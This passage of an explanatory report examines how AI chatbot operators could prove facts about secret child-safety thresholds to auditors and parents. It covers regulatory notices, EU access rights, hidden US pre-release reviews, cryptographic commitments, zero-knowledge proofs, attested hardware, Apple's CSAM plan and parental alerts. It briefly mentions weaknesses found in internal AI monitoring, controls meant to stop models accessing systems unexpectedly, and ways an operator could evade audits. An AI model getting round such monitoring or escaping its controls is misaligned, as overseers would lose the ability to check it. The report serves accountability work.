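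Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". A company can choose which evaluators to invite, how long they have and what they see. An evaluator who insists on better terms may get no access.

Financial and personal ties add to the problem. Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have employee-like access, but Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. METR, whose researcher found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, has said that its access to non-public models and some free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It otherwise takes no payment from them, but some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees.

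Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few qualified auditors. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses system safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Disclosing these ties lets readers discount a favorable report, but it doesn't give auditors the power to demand documents.

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their new internal controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The White House's list of milestones doesn't mention children. California's SB 1119 requires audits of chatbots that children may use, but the first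 audits of existing chatbots aren't due until 2029.

### Answers that companies have to give

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can compel companies to give it information. On 16 October 2025, it sent legal notices to four companies that offer AI companions, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, requiring them to explain how they had protected children between July and September that year. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises their answers.

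The regulator asked for the error rate and confidence score of every tool the companies used at key points to detect harmful material. No company supplied all the figures.

| Service | Answer on error rates | Staff responsible for trust and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Its methods didn't produce an error rate, but included measuring precision and recall | 37 |
| Chai | Described errors only as high, medium or low, depending on the tool | 6.5 |
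| Chub AI | Had no error rate for any tool | 0 |
| Nomi | Had figures for some tools over a year earlier but no longer recorded them | 0 of 7 employees |

eSafety asked Chub AI and Nomi directly and found that they lacked current figures rather than keeping them secret. No attacker could use that fact to find a particular weakness, and it is hard to think of a security reason for withholding it from the public.

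The regulator asked about the error rate, which it defined as the share of a tool's predictions that were wrong. That figure is as misleading as accuracy when dangerous cases are rare. Asking for recall would have been much more useful, because the miss rate is 1 minus recall. Character.AI said it measured recall, so it should be able to give a regulator its miss rate, at least on its own test cases.

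The answers revealed other gaps. Chub AI didn't check users' messages for self-harm at all, and Nomi checked them on only half of its models. None of the four services had robust age checks. Character.AI did direct users to help when it detected self-harm.

eSafety expects companies to answer truthfully, but it didn't test their claims. It lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm, yet also reports Chai's statement that a special model provided "resources and de-escalation". A few test conversations might have shown which was right. The published figures for Nomi also conflict. The text says Nomi had no tools to check for self-harm in the output of 17% of its models, whereas the description of the accompanying chart puts this at 83%. Outsiders can't resolve the difference without the original answers.

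Some companies changed their services during or after the process. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and stopped offering its chat experience to those under 18. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Chai ended free access there from 8 March 2026. Most of a new set of Australian rules on age-restricted material took effect the next day, so those rules may have influenced Chai's decision more than the notice did.

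eSafety withheld some of the information it received, such as details that could affect public safety. But it named the companies and published specific failings, so the public learned a good deal from a confidential process.

### Rights of access in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators and researchers obtain information from the largest online platforms and search engines. Regulators can order a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Researchers can apply for data to study systemic risks, which include harm to minors and to mental health. The rules for obtaining non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025.

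A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves the application, it asks the company for the data. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create a significant security weakness or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. A company that objects must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

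This procedure would suit a study of parent alerts. A company worried about revealing its threshold could offer the number of flags, reviews and alerts instead, and a regulator would judge whether that was enough. But Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is also unclear whether the act covers private chatbot conversations.

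In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on individuals' rights under EU data protection law in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the check had worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that the details were trade secrets.

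The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't exclude all trade secrets in advance.

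A company therefore can't be the only judge of its claim to secrecy. The ruling also supports giving the affected person a useful explanation without revealing the formula. An adult whom ChatGPT has placed in the teen version would learn more from being told that a longer account history would have changed the result than from seeing the weight of each signal.

The right to an explanation covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A wrong age estimate may not have a significant enough effect, and a parent alert that a human reviewer has approved may not count as automated. Someone also has to ask for the explanation, which a 15-year-old who has the adult version by mistake is unlikely to do.

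### Secret rules for the reviewers

Critics can object that confidential access still leaves the public relying on secrecy, because instead of trusting the company alone, people have to trust an auditor or official whose standards are also hidden. This is a fair description of how the US government reviews the most advanced AI models.

In June 2026, an executive order asked developers to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a voluntary framework for the reviews by the start of August but decided not to publish it, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but didn't clearly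 define "state-of-the-art". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the reviews. On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. According to the government's index, as described in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the framework is seven pages long, and another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government said the partners' names came from confidential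 customer lists.

The government cited national security, among other grounds, and said that no part of the records could reasonably be separated and released. Some test methods or customer names plausibly need protection, but the seven pages probably also contain something about who is covered or how long a review lasts that the public could safely read. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

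The government's AI testing centre, CAISI (now called CAISSI), has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings, and outsiders would struggle to notice without published reports.

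#### Publishing the trigger and hiding the tests

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviews before release are reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the time limit and the possible outcomes. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that brought a product under the rules, but kept its assessment methods secret.

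This reverses the usual arrangement for chatbots, in which operators describe the method and withhold the threshold. The difference makes sense because a developer that makes a model less capable to avoid a review usually gives up what it hopes to sell, whereas a teenager can easily reword a message. Developers also need to know in advance whether the rules apply to them.

Some published triggers are easier to avoid than others. De Mooy notes that a developer can keep its training just below a limit on computing power, then use cheaper methods to improve the model. She therefore recommends pairing any such limit with tests of dangerous capabilities, and updating the criteria as the technology changes.

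A Semafor columnist partly defends the government, arguing that there is little to hide yet because nobody has a mature way to certify a model as safe. In the columnist's view, the reviews mainly give the government a head start in understanding new capabilities, including ones useful for cyberattacks, which it would reasonably want to keep private. That is a good reason to classify particular findings. But if the methods are immature, outside experts could help improve them, and the public has more reason to ask what a completed review means.

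De Mooy also asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. A developer could not use these figures to learn how to pass a test. An auditor of parent alerts could similarly publish its definition of a crisis, the number of cases it examined and the share that led to an alert, while keeping the threshold secret. Parents would still have to trust the auditor's work, but they could see what standard it had applied.

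## How an operator can prove facts about a value it keeps secret

An auditor who sees a threshold of 0.64 in September can't tell whether the operator was using 0.80 until the week before. The operator could settle this by publishing a commitment to the value months earlier. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the value without revealing it.

### Fixing a threshold in advance

A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can realistically find two texts that share a hash.

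An operator can commit to its threshold in four steps:

1. On 1 March, it generates 64 random hexadecimal digits and stores them.
2. It writes the threshold and the random digits one after the other and hashes the result.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere it can't later edit, such as a newspaper or a public log.
4. In September, it gives the auditor the threshold and the digits in confidence. The auditor hashes them and compares the result with the published hash.

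If the two hashes match, the auditor knows that the operator fixed this threshold on 1 March. To pass off a different threshold, the operator would need to find other digits that produce the same hash, and it has no practical way of doing so.

The random digits keep outsiders from guessing the threshold. Without them, anyone could use a computer to hash all 100 values from 0.00 to 0.99 in a fraction of a second and see which result matched the published hash. There are 2^256 possible strings of 64 hexadecimal digits, so including one increases the search from 100 values to 100 × 2^256 combinations.

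The operator also has to write the threshold in a fixed format. Otherwise "0.6" followed by "41…" would be the same text as "0.64" followed by "1…", and the operator could later claim either threshold.

The method works equally well for a safety prompt or a set of routing rules. If the operator publishes a new hash whenever it changes one of these, the public gets a dated list of changes. No such list existed when OpenAI changed its criteria for police referrals. The list doesn't show how much has changed, because fixing a typo produces a new hash just as rewriting the policy does.

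A commitment also doesn't show that the operator uses the value. The operator could commit to a threshold of 0.64 and run its classifier at 0.80.

### Proving that a decision followed the rule

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed that an authority commit to its rule in advance and then prove that each decision followed it. They were writing about decisions such as which taxpayers to audit, where publishing the rule would help people cheat. In a 2016 blog post with the same title, they suggested that overseers look for invariants, which are facts about a system that hold whatever the input. For parent alerts, one invariant might be that every conversation scoring above the threshold the operator committed to goes to a reviewer.

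The tool for this is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple one can show that a threshold stayed the same between two audits. It uses a different kind of commitment, based on two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and on arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. To commit to a threshold *t*, written as a whole number such as 64, the operator picks a random number *r* and publishes

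*C* = *g*^*t* × *h*^*r*.

Suppose it does this in March with *r*₁ and again in June with *r*₂. If the threshold is the same both times, dividing one commitment by the other gives

*C*₁ / *C*₂ = *g*^(*t* − *t*) × *h*^(*r*₁ − *r*₂) = *h*^(*r*₁ − *r*₂).

The operator publishes the difference *r*₁ − *r*₂, and anyone can check the equation. The threshold has cancelled out, so nobody learns it. If the two thresholds differed, a power of *g* would remain, and the operator couldn't find a difference that satisfied the equation unless it knew what power of *h* equals *g*.

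The same arithmetic can prove how much a secret value has changed. An operator that lowered its threshold from 64 to 59 could publish the difference, 5, along with the difference between the random numbers. Parents would learn that the system now acts on lower scores, but not what either threshold was.

Proving that a particular decision followed the rule takes far more work. The operator has to show that the committed classifier gives the conversation a certain score and that this score is below the committed threshold. A classifier built on a language model performs billions of multiplications for each message, and the proof has to cover all of them.

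### What the proofs cost

The table gives proving times for four systems that can prove a language model's output. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the time for zkLLM, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the system of the same name. The figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic and its partners released in November 2026, come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

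| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |

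Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model as FlashProve. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

Proofs still take much more computing time than running the model without them. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as a standard system running the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, although a request of 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents.

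An operator that wants to prove facts about its safety system has to prove only the classifier's results, not the chatbot's replies. The updated version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the chatbot's computing. If proving such a classifier's results took 41 times as much computing as running it, proofs for every conversation would need almost ten times as much computing as the chatbot itself (0.237 × 41 ≈ 9.7). Proofs for one conversation in 100 would add about 10%. The operator would have to commit to all its results before an auditor chose the sample. Otherwise, it could alter the results it knew the auditor would check.

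#### Why these systems don't yet suit parent alerts

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, so the long conversations in which chatbots often do worst would not fit. Whoever checks a proof also needs the prompt and the reply, so if an operator used FlashProve unmodified for a classifier, parents couldn't check a proof without reading their child's chat. A teenager who checked one would see whether the classifier had flagged the conversation, so the alerts would no longer be silent.

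Both FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and this output can differ from that of the version companies normally run. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model ranked the same next token highest as the original did at 86.3% of positions. A message might score 0.65 in one version and 0.63 in the other, which would put it on opposite sides of a 0.64 threshold. An operator could avoid the mismatch by running the whole-number version for all users, but it would then have to check that this version detected crises as well as the original.

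Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that an operator with a secret model would leak its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might still reveal something about the weights.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for models as companies run them. The operator commits to its hidden prompts as well as its weights, and the proof covers a random sample of the computation. At the default settings, an operator that gets just under half of the computation wrong can still pass. If exactly half is wrong, each check has a 50% chance of catching it, so all 105 checks miss with probability 2^−105. Song assumes that a cheating operator might make up to 2^64 attempts, which leaves it a chance of success of only about 2^−41. Catching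 an operator that gets a tenth of the computation wrong would take 691 checks of each type instead of 105, and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

Random sampling would be a poor way to check a threshold, because comparing a score with 0.64 is one step among billions and a sample would almost never include it. The proof would have to cover that step every time, as Song's system does for hidden prompts. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version but suggests that an operator could include them by committing to each one as a separate model.

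### Attested hardware

Operators can get similar assurances with less computation by relying on a chip. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. The hardware hashes the program's code when it starts, and can then sign a statement, called an attestation, that a program with this hash received a certain input and produced a certain output. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's or cloud company's public key, and compare the hash with that of the published code.

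*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to show users that an AI agent's replies passed through a guardrail, a program that checks them for safety. The agent stays private, but the guardrail's code is public. In simulated attacks, the team altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply, and verification detected every change.

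Replies and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

The main guardrail in these tests was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that the enclave called through an outside service. The attestation therefore showed that the enclave had sent the text to that service and acted on the answer, but it did not show that the service had run Llama Guard. The classifier caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such an attestation as proof of safety.

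An operator could adapt the design to hide a threshold. The published code would accept the threshold as a secret input, hash it with its random digits, and continue only if the hash matched the public commitment. The attestation would then show that the classifier's score had met the committed threshold, without the complex mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof.

Enclaves can also keep an auditor's material secret from the company. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a company loads its model and an auditor loads the test questions. Neither can see what the other loads, and the enclave publishes only the signed result. Testers of parent alerts could use this to run hundreds of invented crisis conversations through a classifier without letting the operator prepare for them.

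Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, because the enclaves they used didn't support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares a GPU with ordinary processors outside an enclave. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

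Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation requires people to trust the company that makes the hardware or runs the cloud service. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves. But when a company audits itself, an attestation would still be much stronger evidence than its word alone.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered customers neither zero-knowledge proofs nor attested runs of their models. It estimates that zero-knowledge proofs were roughly five to ten years from use and attested hardware two to three. FlashProve came out less than two months later and makes the estimate for zero-knowledge proofs look pessimistic, although FlashProve is still a prototype.

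The most useful early application may be proving which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verification, describes this as feasible with current methods. An auditor could then tell whether its findings still apply to the system in use.

### What a valid proof leaves open

An operator could commit to a threshold of 0.99, apply it to every conversation and miss nearly every crisis. Its proofs would still be valid, because they show only that it used the threshold it committed to.

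A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't show that the classifier recognises danger. If OpenAI's classifier gave Adam Raine's photograph a score of 0%, as his family alleges, a proof would only have confirmed that score. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) makes a related objection to Kroll and colleagues, that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. For example, a proof could confirm that a classifier applies the same committed rule to all teenagers even if it misses the slang of one group.

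An attested test such as Schnabl and colleagues' comes closer to what parents need because it can prove the miss rate on a particular set of conversations. Someone still has to judge which of those conversations are crises and whether the set resembles real conversations.

Human judgement is difficult to include in a proof. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied claims that depend on an outside source, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. They proved that no method can verify all such claims in zero knowledge, even if the person checking has plenty of time. In their example, a company says that a secret molecule passes a set of tests. A sceptical partner could ask the laboratory, but would first have to know the molecule.

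Their way round the problem is to have the laboratory sign each answer with a digital key, so that the company can prove it holds valid signed answers without revealing the molecule. OpenAI's reviewers could similarly sign each decision about a flagged conversation. OpenAI could then prove that a reviewer had decided every case on a committed list, without showing anyone the chats. The signatures wouldn't show that the reviewers had decided correctly, or that they had spent more than a few seconds on each case.

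The hardest thing to prove may be that every conversation passed through the classifier. An operator could supply valid proofs for the conversations it checked and none for the rest. If the classifier timed out and the system let the conversation through anyway, there would be no score to prove anything about. Users could notice a missing proof if the app refused to display replies without one, but the operator usually writes the app too. An auditor would need a count of conversations from another source, such as billing records or an outside group's test accounts.

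### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a system, which it never launched, to detect child sexual abuse material in photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple published more about it than chatbot operators usually publish about their safety systems, and the system used cryptography to limit what Apple itself could see.

Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* describes how the user's phone would compare each photo with an encrypted database of known abuse images before uploading it. The comparison used a perceptual hash, which, unlike an ordinary hash, is meant to stay the same if someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. The phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to each photo. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* shows that the company could read the vouchers of matching photos only once an account had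 enough matches. Human reviewers would then look at the images and report confirmed cases to the US clearing house for child exploitation.

Apple enforced this threshold mathematically. Each matching photo in effect gave Apple one point on a secret curve that contained the key to the vouchers. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. With a threshold of 30, Apple would need 30 points to determine the curve and could learn nothing about the key from 29. Apple therefore couldn't have chosen to read a user's vouchers after 20 matches, whereas a chatbot operator can quietly change its threshold from 0.64 to 0.50.

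Apple also disclosed its threshold after criticism of the original announcement. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that the company said it expected to start at 30 matches. The number was of limited use to offenders, who couldn't see which of their photos matched.

#### What Apple kept back

The database had to stay encrypted, so users couldn't tell what their phones were scanning for. iMore's *Apple shares a security threat review for its new CSAM detection feature* reports that Apple planned to offer a partial check by publishing the database's root hash, a single fingerprint of the whole collection. The hash would have worked like a commitment, because users could have confirmed that their phone had the same database as everyone else's and noticed when it changed.

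The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's rule that an image could enter the database only if child-safety organisations under at least two different governments had supplied it. Auditors could confirm that Apple had followed the rule. 9to5Mac also quotes Apple's argument that if somebody managed to insert other images, nothing would happen unless they also forced Apple's reviewers to cooperate.

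Apple said less about its tests. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, complained that outsiders knew almost nothing about the 100.5 million photos Apple had used, except that about 500,000 were pornographic. Apple had promised never to set the threshold so low that an innocent account had more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flagged. Suppose one harmless photo in a million matches by mistake (an invented figure) and the mistakes are independent. An account with 100,000 photos would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of eight or more false matches, so a threshold of 30 would be extremely cautious. But people often take 20 nearly identical pictures of the same scene, and if one matches by mistake, the others may too. Outsiders couldn't judge how much this raised the risk without knowing what kinds of photo Apple had tested.

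Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers extracted the matching program from existing iPhone software and produced different images that it treated as the same. Apple replied that the extracted program wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. A program that runs on every customer's phone is much harder to keep secret than a classifier on an operator's servers, so Apple would have done better to let researchers test it before the announcement.

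#### Why Apple dropped it

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, it said that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

Those reasons have little to do with what Apple had withheld. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that security researchers and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that governments would abuse the system. Publishing the root hash could reveal that the database had changed, and the two-government rule made it harder to add images secretly. Neither measure would stop a government from openly passing a law requiring Apple to search for political material as well.

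Apple could have answered the complaints about secrecy with more information about its test photos and earlier access for researchers. But people who didn't want their phones to search their photos at all would still have objected if Apple had published every detail. Some teenagers will likewise object to a chatbot that may tell their parents what they write, even if its operator can prove which threshold it used.

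## What parents can check for themselves

Parents have a settings page and may get a message from OpenAI if something goes wrong. Few will verify a cryptographic proof or run 300 test conversations. The table sorts the questions a parent might ask by who can answer them.

| A parent's question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is my child's account still linked to mine? | The parent, in the settings |
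| Which controls are on? | The parent, in the settings |
| Have I received an alert, and about what kind of danger? | The parent |
| How often do alerts miss a clear disclosure? | Outside testers, roughly |
| How long do alerts take? | Outside testers, roughly |
| Why did no alert come last night? | Only OpenAI |
| Did a reviewer read my child's chat and decide against an alert? | Only OpenAI |

### What the settings show

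A parent can see whether a teenager has accepted the invitation to link accounts, and gets a notice if the teenager later unlinks them. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so a second parent will never receive an alert.

The controls are worth checking more than once, because OpenAI changes the defaults. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI stated that the setting allowing it to use a teenager's chats to improve its models was off by default. By late November, it stated that the setting was on by default.

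A control that is switched on may also do less than a parent expects. OpenAI warns that some changes apply only to new conversations. Common Sense Media found that teenagers could get round both ChatGPT's blocked hours and the hours set aside for its tutoring mode. It also warned that parents who see ChatGPT treat their child as a 13-year-old may assume the teen protections are on, even though the account is still an adult one.

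A feature may not work yet when it is announced. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but didn't switch them on until 10 September, so for 23 days parents could have relied on alerts that the system couldn't send. Common Sense Media says OpenAI didn't tell parents when the alerts went live. OpenAI is now introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends a teenager's account because of a serious concern about violence. Some accounts don't have these notices yet, and OpenAI's help article gives parents no way to check whether theirs does.

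### Why silence is hard to interpret

Suppose a parent linked the accounts a month ago and has heard nothing since. There are several possible reasons:

- The teenager has not written anything dangerous.
- The danger is one that OpenAI doesn't send alerts about.
- The classifier or a reviewer missed it.
- The alert is late, or got lost on the way. Ersoz and colleagues note that an email system may also hold messages back and send them in batches.
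- Alerts are not active on the account.

A reviewer might also hold back an alert on purpose. One of the invented teenagers in Common Sense Media's alert test lived with an abusive father and wrote that she would be in danger if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure, but a careful reviewer could have decided against sending it. OpenAI doesn't say in its help article whether reviewers may do this.

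How far silence should reassure a parent depends on how many crises lead to an alert. If *p* is the chance of a crisis before the parent considers the silence, and *c* is the share of crises that lead to an alert, the chance of a crisis given that no alert has come is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*),

ignoring false alarms. The table applies this to two invented families. In one, the parents have no particular reason to worry and put the chance of a crisis at 1%. In the other, they have noticed warning signs and put it at 30%.

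| Share of crises that lead to an alert | Chance of a crisis after silence, if it was 1% | Chance of a crisis after silence, if it was 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (alerts inactive) | 1% | 30% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 2% |

Worried parents learn almost nothing from not receiving an alert if the system catches 20% of crises, but they learn a good deal if it catches 80%. They can't tell which is closer to the truth, because OpenAI hasn't published the detection rate.

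Parents could test the alerts by typing a crisis message into their child's account, but this would take up reviewers' time and leave a false record on the account. If an alert arrived, they would know that every step had worked once. If none arrived, they would not know why, and one missing alert is compatible with an alert rate of up to 95%.

An operator could add a test button, like the one on a smoke alarm, that sends a harmless message through the same channels as a real alert. It could also show when alerts became active. Parents could then rule out an inactive link or a wrong phone number. The test wouldn't involve the classifier, so it would reveal nothing about the threshold. OpenAI's help article doesn't describe such a button.

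### Four questions from August 2026

When the teen version of ChatGPT launched, Torney and Radesky warned that alerts that fail too often or arrive too late could give parents a false sense of safety. The table shows what would count as an answer to each of their four questions about detection and alerts. None of the answers would reveal a threshold, though two would take considerable work.

| Question | A sufficient answer | How OpenAI could get it |
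|---|---|---|
| How well does OpenAI detect teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age? | Share of known teenagers whom the system treats as adults | Recruit teenagers whose age it has confirmed, and test logged-out use separately |
| How many parents and teenagers have linked accounts? | The number, and the share of teen accounts | Count them |
| How long do alerts take? | The typical delay, and the delay for the slowest tenth | Take both from its records |
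| How often does the system fail to send an alert? | Share of crises in a test set that led to no alert | Run scripted conversations, and have clinicians check a sample of real ones |

A miss rate of 18%, for example, could result from a threshold of 0.3 with one classifier or 0.8 with another, so people who can't see the scores can't work out the threshold from the miss rate.

The number of linked accounts may matter more than any setting. If 10% of teenagers have linked accounts, and the system catches 70% of their crises, parents hear about 7% of all teenage crises, assuming these teenagers are as likely to have a crisis as others. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% would raise this to 9%. Getting another 10% of teenagers to link their accounts would raise it to 14%.

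When Common Sense Media later published its test results, it noted that OpenAI had released no feature-level safety data that would let a parent check the claims made at launch.

#### An earlier test by a family safety group

Parents can also read an independent test by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit whose members include Apple, Google and TikTok. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, Zhu used a simulated teen account to test the controls. Some safeguards worked as intended, but Zhu raised concerns about how ChatGPT established a user's age, delays before controls took effect, exposure to risky content, and purchases inside chats. In *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026), the security company Malwarebytes quotes FOSI's conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content."

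TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) says that the test dates from November 2025 and can't show how the current product performs. Parents who see only the test's conclusion could easily miss this. A test with one simulated account can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is.

OpenAI is now a member of FOSI, according to FOSI's *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member*. The 2025 findings were unflattering to OpenAI, but its membership is relevant when judging any later test.

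### How many parents use the controls

OpenAI hasn't said how many families have linked accounts, and figures for other services suggest the share may be small. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the monitoring tools. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teen accounts had supervision switched on by the end of 2022.

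Controls on the device itself are more popular. In spring 2026, FOSI (2026) surveyed 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States, and 1,003 of each in Australia. Among families with smartphone access, 49% had parental controls on the phone and 68% had at least one household rule. Disney and TikTok helped pay for the research.

Between 81% and 86% of the parents and children whose families used controls said the controls worked. That is believable for a time limit, because everyone can see the phone lock. The same answer would mean much less for an alert, because families don't find out about most of the alerts they should have received. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone made a similar criticism in their 2023 review of research on parental controls, which the Assembly's paper cites. Most studies relied on parents' opinions of the tools, and even those found a mixture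 of good, bad and no effects.

It is harder to find out how well parents understand the controls. FOSI's chief executive, Stephen Balkam, told Fortune (2025) that many parents in an earlier survey admitted asking their children to help set up the controls. A teenager who links the accounts for a parent will probably know more about the alerts than the parent does. There seems to be no survey of whether parents know which dangers trigger a chatbot alert or how long an alert takes.

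Many parents don't know that their teenager uses AI chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,458 US parents of 13- to 17-year-olds whether their teenager used them. Of these parents, 51% said yes, whereas 64% of teenagers said they used them, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, and more than four in ten said no parent had ever talked with them about AI safety.

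Parents who do get involved want to hear about much more than OpenAI's alerts cover. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents 12 invented exchanges that looked harmless at first sight. In one, a child asked about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better. Most of the parents wanted an immediate notification, such as a text message, when their child raised a sensitive or worrying subject. But they were judging single exchanges, and might feel differently after a month of alerts.

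### What teenagers gain and lose

OpenAI's alerts name the type of danger but include no part of the conversation, and its support staff can't provide a transcript. This protects the teenager's privacy, but it also means a parent can't tell a real crisis from song lyrics or a bad joke without asking the teenager.

Giving parents the transcript would solve that problem, but experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) feared that constant oversight would destroy the openness that made such chatbots useful to young people. They thought explicit talk of self-harm or suicide justified telling parents, but ordinary sadness or loneliness did not. The parents in the study wanted to be notified about more than that, with context and advice on what to do, but they didn't want raw transcripts.

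Common Sense Media recommends adding the time of the conversation to alerts. One of its alerts came three days after the first crisis-level message, and a parent needs to know when the danger occurred. An exact time could help a teenager work out which message triggered the alert, so an operator might give only the day and whether it was morning, afternoon or night.

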